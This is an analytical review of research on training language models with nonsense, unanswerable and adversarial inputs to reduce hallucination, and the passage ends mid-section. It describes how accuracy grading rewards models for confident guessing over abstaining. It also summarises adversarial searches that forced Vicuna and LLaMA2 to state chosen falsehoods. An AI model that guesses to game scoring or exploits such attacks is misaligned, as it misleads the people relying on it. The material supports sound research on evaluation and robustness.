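# Training language models on unrealistic and out-of-distribution inputs to reduce output errors

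## What odd inputs are and why training on them might reduce errors

Large language models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible statements that are false or that the material they were given does not support. Odd inputs, such as a meaningless question, a problem with a number missing or a passage containing a false statement, can trigger this. One proposed remedy is to train models on odd inputs until they respond sensibly, in the hope that this will also reduce mistakes on other inputs.

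In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020) questioned GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, starting each session with OpenAI's default prompt of five factual questions and their answers. GPT-3 answered many ordinary questions well, but when Lacker asked "How many bonks are in a quoit?", it replied that there are three. It also said that the sun has one eye and that James I was president of the United States in 1620.

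Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded that GPT-3 was only completing the conversation as its AI character would, and that in Lacker's prompt this character had an answer to everything. Cammarata added an instruction to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two example nonsense questions. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) describes Arram Sabeti's test of the new prompt, in which GPT-3 now answered the bonks question with "yo be real". However, it gave "yo" a probability of only about 36% as the first word, against 17.5% for the next most likely word, "A". When Sabeti forced the reply to begin with "A", GPT-3 answered that a quoit has two bonks.

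GPT-3 gave a different reply without any retraining, because the text before the question was different. It must therefore already have had some way of telling sense from nonsense that the default prompt did not bring out. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, could make such a change permanent.

Training on odd inputs could also make side effects permanent, such as flagging sensible questions as nonsense. Sabeti wrote a longer prompt with more examples, and GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which people get wrong too. But it accepted only 29 of 36 sensible questions. At first it flagged "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed that.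 Other errors were harder to fix. The prompt contained a nonsense question about where rocks learn to play piano, and GPT-3 then flagged the question of where people learn to play piano.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that prompts of this sort teach GPT-3 to separate the usual from the unusual rather than the meaningful from the meaningless. Davis was responding to *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a post in which GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to a question about the size of the house where the writer Lysander Spooner grew up. Davis told GPT-3 to reply with the answer, "I don't know", or "yo be real" for pure nonsense. It replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis thought it did better than chance on this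 very small sample, but not reliably. Training can have the same problem as prompting, because a few nonsense examples are compatible with several rules, including "flag what is meaningless", "flag what is rare" and "flag what begins with How".

### Five kinds of odd input

The inputs that researchers have tried fall roughly into five kinds.

- *Random text.* Sabeti typed strings such as "i43iiu3098w09fwjij4?", and GPT-3 flagged them with high confidence.
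- *Nonsensical or impossible questions.* "How much does red weigh?" is grammatical and uses only real words, but no weight is the right answer. Questions with a false premise belong here too, like the one about the president in 1620.
- *Questions with missing information.* Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite an item from a test of social bias. A Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. Nothing in the story settles it, so the correct answer is "I don't know".
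- *Misleading context.* The question is sound, but the material supplied with it is not. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe training passages in which a plausible wrong name replaces the right one, and others that come with irrelevant "distractor documents".
- *Adversarial changes to a normal prompt.* Someone alters an ordinary question on purpose so that the model fails, for instance with a misspelling or an extra string of characters, although a person would read the question as before. Adversarial training uses the alterations that hurt the model most as training examples.

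A model may also not know the answer to an ordinary question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a popular chatbot that produced three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers. An unfamiliar question like this has an answer that the model does not know, whereas an unanswerable question has no correct answer for anyone, because information is missing, a premise is false or the words mean nothing. The right response to both is to abstain, which here includes declining to answer, saying "I don't know" and pointing out what is wrong with the question. The two kinds of question are easy to confuse. Half of Sabeti's ten "unknowable" questions, including one asking for Larry Page's email password, got the reply meant for nonsense.

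### Distance from pretraining and distance from fine-tuning

An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A language model has at least two sets of training data, the huge body of text used in pretraining and the much smaller set used in fine-tuning, so whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on which set is meant. Misspellings, for example, may never occur in a carefully edited fine-tuning set but are common in pretraining text from the web. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tries to make typos new to its model by training it from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. The experiment then inserts one typo into each of a chosen share of the words.

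Researchers can measure the two distances separately. Yang and colleagues describe a detection method that uses the ratio p_fine-tuned(x) / p_pretrained(x), the probability of an input x under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the pretrained one. Fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the fine-tuning data, so a low ratio marks an input as unlike that data, even if pretraining covered plenty of text like the input.

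Training on odd inputs usually means fine-tuning, so it matters how well the effects of fine-tuning carry over to other kinds of input. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) did not study odd inputs, but it compared two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on facts the model already knew and the other on facts that were new to it. When training stopped early, the copy trained on known facts scored 9 percentage points higher on new questions from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Its lead shrank to 4 points on a similar set of questions and almost disappeared on MMLU, a broad test with a quite different format. If the effects of abstention training fade in the same way, a model trained on nonsense trivia may be no better at handling an incomplete contract.

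The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether a model's success on out-of-distribution inputs comes mainly from pretraining or from fine-tuning, and suggests that fine-tuning may be less essential after broad enough pretraining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can also look robust simply because a test resembles its pretraining data. The bonks question has been on the web since 2020, so a good reply to it from a current model is weak evidence that the model handles odd inputs well.

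### Two meanings of robustness

"Robust" can mean that a model gives the same correct answer despite a disturbance, or that it notices when no answer is warranted. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines both. For adversarial inputs, a disturbance δ turns the prompt X into X′ = X + δ, and the output must not change (Y′ = Y). For out-of-distribution inputs, the output must belong to the set {Y′, NotKnown}, so either the right answer to the new input or a refusal is acceptable.

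Two of Sabeti's questions illustrate the difference. GPT-3 correctly gave Sacramento as the capital of California, and flagged a question about the capital of Ninety. If a user misspells the state as "Californa", the answer should still be Sacramento. Replacing "California" with "Ninety" is also a small change, but it leaves no capital to name. A model that has learned to ignore disturbances in its input might treat "Ninety" as a slip for some real place and answer, while a model that has learned to flag strange wording might refuse to answer the question about "Californa". Progress on one kind of robustness therefore doesn't prove progress on the other, and training for one could conceivably damage the other.

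A model should usually give the same answer when an input is changed adversarially, and abstain when the input is nonsense or lacks necessary information. When the context is misleading but the model knows the right answer, it should ignore the false passage. If the passage was its only source, it should say that it cannot tell.

### Three claims

The case for training on odd inputs starts from what models learn by default. If nearly every question in the fine-tuning data has an answer, a model learns to supply one, much as GPT-3 did after Lacker's five examples. Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, connect a model's default response to unfamiliar queries with the unfamiliar examples it met in fine-tuning. Change the responses in those examples, and the default should change too. How much else changes is the disputed part,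 and it helps to split the proposal into three claims of rising strength:

1. Training on one kind of odd input reduces errors on that kind.
2. It also reduces errors on other kinds of odd input.
3. It also reduces errors on ordinary inputs.

The claims that training on one kind of odd input helps with other kinds and with ordinary inputs are claims of transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of inputs or tasks that were not in the training. Transfer depends largely on which rule the model learns. A model that learns only to refuse made-up nouns will do better on those, but one that learns something more general, such as checking whether it has grounds for an answer, could also do better on an ordinary question about a birthday it has learned imperfectly.

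Even a general check would miss some errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that models miscount the letters in a word partly because they process text in chunks larger than letters. The question itself isn't odd, so the check would have nothing to detect. Their analysis also shows that cleaning up the pretraining text and adding abstentions to it would not resolve most hallucinations. That result concerns pretraining, so it does not rule out gains from later training, but it is a reason not to assume the strongest claim is true.

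*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that using rewards to train a model to refuse unanswerable questions did not hurt its performance on other tasks. This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the training reduces errors on ordinary inputs.

### Measuring errors and abstention

The invented figures below are for a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. They compare a model before training on odd inputs, the same model after that training, and a model that answers "I don't know" to every question.

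| Outcome | Before training | After training | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right answer | 70 | 66 | 0 |
| Answerable: wrong answer | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Answerable: abstention | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Unanswerable: abstention | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Unanswerable: invented answer | 90 | 20 | 0 |

Training lowers accuracy, the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, from 70% to 66%. The rate of correct abstention, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, rises from 10% to 80%. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of abstention tests, calls this measure "abstention recall". The over-abstention rate, which *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, rises from 0% to 20%.

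The model that always abstains gets a perfect score on the unanswerable half. It also makes no errors anywhere, against 120 for the untrained model and 34 for the trained one, and it is useless. A fall in errors, or a rise in abstention, therefore means little until one has seen the answerable half as well. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, combines the halves in a harmonic mean:

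HM = 2 × (accuracy on answerable × accuracy on unanswerable) / (accuracy on answerable + accuracy on unanswerable)

In this case, the result is about 0.18 before training, 0.72 after training, and 0 for the model that always abstains. A stricter method pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable twin and gives credit only when the model handles both correctly. *Dr. No* calls this score "dual accuracy", but *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same name for reporting the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions side by side.

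The simple rate overstates over-abstention, which strictly means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. In the table, the trained model abstains on 20 answerable questions but has only 4 fewer right answers than before training. If no wrong answer became right, the other 16 abstentions replaced wrong answers.

Something similar happens with real models. Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When they added an instruction to always make a best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. For every 100 questions, the instruction replaced about 62 abstentions with roughly 6 right answers and 56 errors. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini ranks below the older o4-mini on accuracy alone, though o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8%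 wrong.

None of these numbers shows why a model abstained. GPT-3 gives the same reply, "Yo be real", whether it has detected a meaningless question or an unlucky first word. For this reason, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which tests models on answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems, also measures whether the model correctly explains why a problem is unanswerable.

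## Theories of how fragility and hallucination are related

A model is fragile when a change to its input that should not matter changes its output. Training on odd inputs is more likely to reduce ordinary errors if fragility and hallucination have a common cause. Some researchers have described them as the same defect, others have described them as opposite defects, and others explain hallucination without mentioning fragility. These views lead to different expectations about the effects of such training.

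### Hallucinations as adversarial examples

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) proposed that hallucinations may be "another view of adversarial examples", altered inputs that make a model fail. Earlier explanations blamed flawed training data or a model's overfitting to it. Yao and colleagues argued that there is a more basic weakness, which is that suitable changes to the input can make a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, produce any output.

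Their Theorem 1 concerns attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. The network first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding. For each position i, an attention block then outputs a weighted average:

o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V e_j

Here e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, W_V is a matrix that the model learned in training, and the weights A_ij are positive and add up to 1. Suppose someone wants the block to output W_V e_t, the value of some chosen token t. They add the shift δ_j = e_t − e_j to each embedding, so that every position now holds e_t. The output becomes

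Σ_j A_ij W_V e_t = W_V e_t × Σ_j A_ij = W_V e_t

whatever the weights are.

The algebra is right, but it proves much less than the claim about hallucination. The shift can be any size, and it replaces the whole input, including the question, with the target token repeated at every position. An adversarial example in the usual sense changes the input only slightly. The proof also covers a single attention block, whereas a language model stacks dozens of them with other computations in between. It lets embeddings move freely, but a user can only type real tokens. The proof also doesn't distinguish true outputs from false ones, since the same shift would make the block output the value of a correct answer. Making a model produce a chosen output doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw, since a user can get any sentence out of a chatbot by asking it to repeat that sentence.

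The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Yao and colleagues adjusted the input embeddings of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, and got the whole model, not just one block, to output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The remaining tokens rarely occur in ordinary queries.

They then turned to prompts made of real tokens. They collected common-sense questions that the models answered correctly, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, and wrote a false answer to each. An automated search looked for a prompt that would make the model give the false answer. It succeeded this often:

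| Starting point of the search | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Random tokens | 80.77% | 30.77% |

All four figures are multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably had only 26 questions. On LLaMA2-7B-chat, the search from random tokens succeeded in 23.08% of cases with 10 tokens and 65.38% with 30. Both models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

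The bottom row shows that some nonsense strings, among an astronomical number, trigger a particular falsehood, not that nonsense in general makes models hallucinate. In the run that Yao and colleagues traced step by step, Vicuna-7B expressed confusion at the initial random string, which is roughly the right response. It stated the falsehood only after the search had chosen tokens to elicit it, and some of those tokens hinted at the answer. For the false claim that Barry Diller founded Apple, the search had inserted "Barry". Training on random strings would almost certainly never include a string that triggers a particular falsehood in this way.

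There is also a gap between a forced error and an ordinary one. The chatbot that gave three wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation was replying to a plain question that nobody had tampered with. Yao and colleagues showed that attacks can produce hallucinations, but not that everyday hallucinations arise in the same way. (Jin and colleagues have since claimed that hallucinations share one optimisation structure with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.)

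Yao and colleagues called adversarial training the most effective defence so far, but thought it too resource-intensive for large language models. They tried a less demanding defence based on entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The model refuses if the entropy of the first word of its reply is above a threshold. At a threshold of 1.6, it still answered all the original questions, and refused 46.1% of the random-token prompts and 61.5% of the altered questions. About half of the attacks thus produced detectable uncertainty, much like GPT-3's 36% for "yo". However, the models could answer all the original questions, so the test doesn't show how often the threshold would block a correct answer to a harder question, or catch a wrong answer to an unfamiliar one.

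### The neural uncertainty principle

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, argue almost the reverse, that fragility and hallucination are opposite extremes of a single trade-off. They start from the loss, a measure of how bad a model's prediction is, and its gradient with respect to the input, which measures how much the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Attackers use this gradient to find damaging changes to the input.

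Zhang and colleagues consider many inputs at once and weight each by the square of its loss, so that the inputs the model handles worst count most. They then pick a direction in the space of inputs and plot each input's position along it against the model's sensitivity to a nudge in that direction. Two features of the resulting cloud of points matter:

- Δp is the spread in sensitivity. When it is large, small changes to an input can more often cause large changes in the loss.
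- Δm\* is the thickness of the cloud, measured along whichever mixture of position and sensitivity makes it thinnest. A thin cloud means that similar inputs have similar sensitivities, which Zhang and colleagues associate with high accuracy on normal inputs.

The principle is that

Δm\* × Δp ≥ 1/2

so the cloud cannot be extremely thin while the model is uniformly insensitive. Training an image classifier to draw sharp boundaries between categories makes Δm\* small. Close to the limit, Δp then has to grow, and an attacker can flip some images with tiny changes. Zhang and colleagues place hallucinating language models at the other extreme, far above the limit, in what they call the high-slack regime. There the prompt barely constrains what comes next, many continuations fit it about equally well, and the model drifts towards whatever its training made likely.

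The inequality comes from quantum mechanics, where it is called the Robertson–Schrödinger relation, a more general form of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Zhang and colleagues use only the mathematics and do not assume that neural networks have quantum effects. Under mild conditions, the inequality holds for almost any smooth loss function, including that of an untrained network, so it cannot by itself explain any effect of training. It also treats inputs as continuous, which is an idealisation because prompts are made of separate tokens.

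More importantly, the inequality only sets a lower limit of 1/2 on the product of Δm\* and Δp. In an invented example where Δm\* is 0.5 and Δp is 1, the product is exactly at the limit, so halving Δm\* forces Δp up to at least 2. But if Δm\* is 4 and Δp is 2, the product is 8, sixteen times the limit, and both could be halved without reaching it. The inequality therefore imposes no trade-off in the high-slack regime, where hallucination is supposed to occur.

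Zhang and colleagues cannot read off slack for a single prompt, so they use a stand-in. They write all the numbers in the prompt's embeddings as one long list x and the corresponding gradients as another list p, subtract each list's mean, and compute the absolute cosine:

c = |x · p| / (‖x‖ ‖p‖)

The result is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are uncorrelated. A low value is meant to indicate that the prompt has a weak influence on the model, and so a higher risk of hallucination. The calculation happens before the model starts its answer, so the loss measures how well the model predicts the words of the prompt, not whether the answer will be true.

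Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by giving 500 undergraduate mathematics problems to deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5, a small open model. Five other language models judged whether each answer contained confident but wrong or unsupported reasoning. The table compares the cosine with three other warning signs computed from the prompt. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

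| Warning sign | AUROC, unanimous judges | AUROC, at least 80% of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Low cosine | 0.694 | 0.696 |
| Low logit margin (a small lead for the model's top choice of token) | 0.685 | 0.673 |
| High entropy | 0.532 | 0.502 |
| High loss on the prompt | 0.351 | 0.326 |

The cosine predicted errors better than chance, but hardly better than the logit margin, a standard measure that isn't based on the uncertainty principle. Under unanimous judging, their 95% confidence intervals are nearly identical, at 0.58 to 0.79 for the cosine and 0.57 to 0.79 for the margin. Loss on the prompt also predicts errors, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. With *low* loss as the warning sign, its AUROC is 0.649 and 0.674. In this test, problems with predictable wording led to more hallucination, and that predictability alone predicts errors nearly as well as the cosine does.

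In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of the problems in five ways each and used each score to pick the most promising wording. Picking the wording with the highest cosine gave the best-judged answer, or one tied for best, 83% of the time, compared with 81% for the logit margin, 78% for prompt loss and 77% for entropy. Entropy had been almost no use for predicting hallucination, so its 77% suggests that many problems probably had several equally good wordings. The cosine led more clearly on average shortfall from the best wording, at 0.433 against 0.591 for the margin.

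The image experiments complicate the idea of a single scale. As image classifiers trained, the cosine fell towards zero for the images they got right and stayed high for those they got wrong. Zhang and colleagues say that training moves correctly classified images into a high-slack regime, but in language models they associate high slack with hallucination. This reversal may be due to a difference in the loss, which for images depends on the true label. But if high slack is a good sign in one kind of model and a bad sign in another, the principle does not yet establish that fragility and hallucination lie on a single scale.

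### Could lower sensitivity mean more hallucination?

Zhang and colleagues worry that eliminating hallucination could make language models as fragile as image classifiers. If developers tie each prompt tightly to particular continuations, they suggest, replacing a word with a synonym might change the whole answer. Training on odd inputs may carry the reverse risk. Adversarial training teaches a model to react less to changes in its input, which might make it hallucinate more.

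Training a model to be less sensitive to its input might increase hallucination if the model also learned to overlook changes that matter, such as "Ninety" in place of "California", but the inequality does not imply that this would happen. If language models have as much slack as Zhang and colleagues believe, sensitivity could fall a long way without anything else getting worse. Their description of the hallucinating extreme doesn't help much either, because they call sensitivity there "uncontrolled" at one point and suggest that it is "vanishingly small" at another. Δp also combines all changes along a direction, whereas the result of training would depend on *which* changes the model learned to ignore. Learning to ignore misspellings would be harmless, unlike learning to ignore the word "not".

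The language experiments cannot settle the question because they involved neither retraining the model nor attacking it. Zhang and colleagues did retrain image classifiers, and their results are a reason for caution about transfer. Their method, ConjMask, covers the parts of difficult training images where pixel value and gradient combine most strongly. They tested it on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, measuring its accuracy under two attacks with the same small limit on pixel changes but different objectives.

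| Training | Normal images | PGD-20 attack | APGD-DLR attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask plus a penalty on extreme output scores | 87.64% | 62.71% | 43.29% |

ConjMask gave excellent protection against one attack and almost none against the other. The extra penalty fixed most of that weakness but somewhat reduced protection against the first attack. Since robustness carried over so poorly between two attacks on the same photographs, it may not carry over from nonsense questions to ordinary ones.

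### Errors from perfect data and ordinary questions

In the third theory, errors arise even without an attacker or unusual input. OpenAI's 2025 preprint and the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a model pretrained on error-free text should still make some errors.

Kalai and his co-authors divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and imagine a quiz. Half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. For each item, the task is to decide whether it is valid. A language model can take this quiz without writing anything: if it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, that counts as a vote for "valid". Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and err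 the probability that it produces an error when it does write. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two ways to fail the quiz:

1. *The model accepts an error.* The quiz contains any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model gives an accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore writes that error at least twice as often as the quiz asks about it.
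2. *The model rejects a valid text.* Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so all rejected valid texts together have at most |V|/|E|. Yet a calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Whatever the valid texts there don't receive has to go to errors.

For example, a question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the version of the theorem with prompts is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model misjudges 20% of the quiz items and δ is 0.02 (both invented figures), it must give wrong birthdays at least 37% of the time.

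How badly a model does on the quiz depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen, but birthdays are arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and his co-authors derive a more specific bound in which the hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, apart from correction terms that shrink as the data grow. If 20% of birthday facts in the pretraining data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once matters because it estimates how many facts are missing from the data altogether, an idea due to Alan Turing.

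Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually get many mentions, so references to them should contain few one-off facts. Kalai and his co-authors suggest that these errors may instead arise because the model itself is a poor fit for the task. Their simplest example is an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of". It therefore makes the same prediction for both, though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on.

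The OpenAI preprint lists out-of-distribution prompts as a separate source of error. The theorem assumes that the model faces the same distribution of prompts it was trained on, and the preprint notes that error rates may be even higher when this isn't so. Its example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may answer wrongly if it has mostly seen the familiar trick question about unequal materials. Eliminating such errors would not reduce hallucinations about birthdays.

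The bound constrains only models with a small δ, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling that probability would lower the loss. The bound does not constrain a model that always replies "I don't know", or a system that looks up answers in a fixed list and says "I don't know" to everything else, because both have a large δ. Adding more abstentions to the pretraining text does not remove the constraint, because a calibrated model learns how often people in the text say "I don't know" and still has to assign the remaining probability to answers. Later training can deliberately break calibration, for example by fine-tuning the model to abstain.

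### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai et al. argue that hallucinations persist, even if later training can remove them, because of the tests developers use to compare and select models. Under accuracy grading, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore averages 0.01 points, more than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench offered any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

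Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose probability of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60%, it should abstain, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

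| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

How answers are graded can reverse a ranking, such as o4-mini's lead over GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. If a model loses one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. A model that never answered would score 0, higher than both.

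Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy grading discourages a simple fix for hallucination. Four leading models of the time answered each SimpleQA question twice, and each model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system replied "I don't know". This lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with a penalty of 1 for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix. When the prompt stated the grading rule, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the system picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

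Stating the rule was not enough by itself. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, yet without the fix all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering. So a model may take the penalty into account and still overestimate its chance of being right. A fairer test can reveal this problem but doesn't fix it. The experiment also changed only prompts and scoring. It shows that scoring by accuracy gives developers a reason to prefer guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from that preference.

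### What each theory predicts for training

Theorem 1 does not predict how training on odd inputs would affect hallucination, because its proof holds for any matrix W_V and training therefore cannot make it false. The broader idea that hallucinations are adversarial examples implies that training against the most damaging alterations should also reduce ordinary hallucinations, and that robustness and truthfulness should rise together. Random strings should be less useful for training, because they triggered a chosen falsehood only after a search had modified them.

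According to the uncertainty principle, improving robustness could reduce truthfulness, and vice versa. A model trained to depend more closely on its prompt should hallucinate less but might become easier to disrupt, while one trained to ignore changes to its prompt might hallucinate more. These tradeoffs are unavoidable only near the limit. With enough slack, both failures could decline together, as they would if hallucinations were adversarial examples. The cosine is only a proxy for one component of slack, so almost any result would fit the theory unless someone first established how close the model was to the limit.

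The analysis by Kalai et al. gives the most definite prediction, and the least encouraging one for the strong claim that training on odd inputs can cure ordinary errors. If a developer rewards a model for abstaining on impossible questions but still grades ordinary questions by accuracy, the highest-scoring policy is to abstain on the impossible ones and guess on ordinary ones, such as a person's birthday. A model that confuses the two kinds of question may abstain on both for a while, which would look like transfer, but further training would reward it for telling them apart. Ordinary errors should fall reliably only if wrong answers to ordinary questions are also penalized, or if the fine-tuning examples include unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" as the answer. The "blind guess" hypothesis, which concerns what a model says when it has little else to go on, gives a reason to expect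 such examples to matter.

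## Experiments on what models learn to say when they do not know

In 2024, Kang and colleagues described a fine-tuned model's default reply to unfamiliar questions as an intelligent "blind guess". They tested whether they could change this reply by changing the answers to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data.

### The blind-guess hypothesis

Suppose a model is learning to answer trivia questions. If pretraining has already linked a question to its answer, fine-tuning only has to teach the model to state it. Without such a link, the exact answer is hard to learn, but the model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer usually goes with questions it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues define the best guess of this kind as

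P_unf(y) = argmin_P(y) Σ_(x_i, s_i) ∈ D_unf L(P(y), s_i)

- D_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data.
- x_i is the question in example i, and s_i is its training signal, which is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning.
- P(y) is a probability distribution over responses y, and has to be the same for every question.
- L is the loss, and "argmin" picks the distribution with the lowest total loss.

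In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target answer. A model that does not know the answer can minimize its average loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is the target. If half of the targets for unfamiliar questions are B and half are C, giving B and C 50% each results in an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Giving A, B, C and D 25% each results in an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

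The hypothesis is that models learn P_unf during fine-tuning and fall back on it whenever they later meet an unfamiliar question.

### Changing the labels

Kang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They first measured how well the pretrained model did on each question. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, so the unfamiliar questions included some where the correct letter was still the model's most likely answer.

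They then fine-tuned two copies of the model. For one copy, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. For the other, half were B and half were C. Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the copy with even targets moved towards 25% for each letter, and those of the B/C copy moved towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D.

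For TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short open answers, a question was unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. This time there were three sets of labels:

| Labels in fine-tuning | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, correct answers on the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
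| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | "I don't know" about equally often at every level of familiarity |

The results with random labels show that "I don't know" has to be paired with the questions that this particular model cannot answer, and that seeing the label often is not enough. Kang and colleagues got similar results with Mistral 7B, another open model.

### Changing the rewards

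Reinforcement learning has no target answers, so the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one scheme abstaining also cost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. A random guess among four options earns on average

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75

This beats abstaining at −3 but loses to abstaining at 0. More generally, a model with probability q of being right earns 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3 by answering. When abstaining earns 0, answering therefore pays only if q is above 0.6. (The confidence threshold that Kalai and his co-authors later proposed for grading gives the same rule at t = 0.6.)

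As the arithmetic predicts, the models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining lost them 3 points, and increasingly abstained when it carried no penalty. The same happened on TriviaQA, where a random guess is nearly always wrong but still can't score below −3.

Both schemes started from models already fine-tuned to abstain on 40% or 50% of questions. This probably mattered, because reinforcement learning can only reward replies that a model sometimes gives.

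### Conservative reward models

"I don't know" is too crude a response when the question calls for a long answer, such as a biography, because the model can usually state some of the facts correctly. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning to reward each true statement and penalise each false one. Checking every statement is slow, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score.

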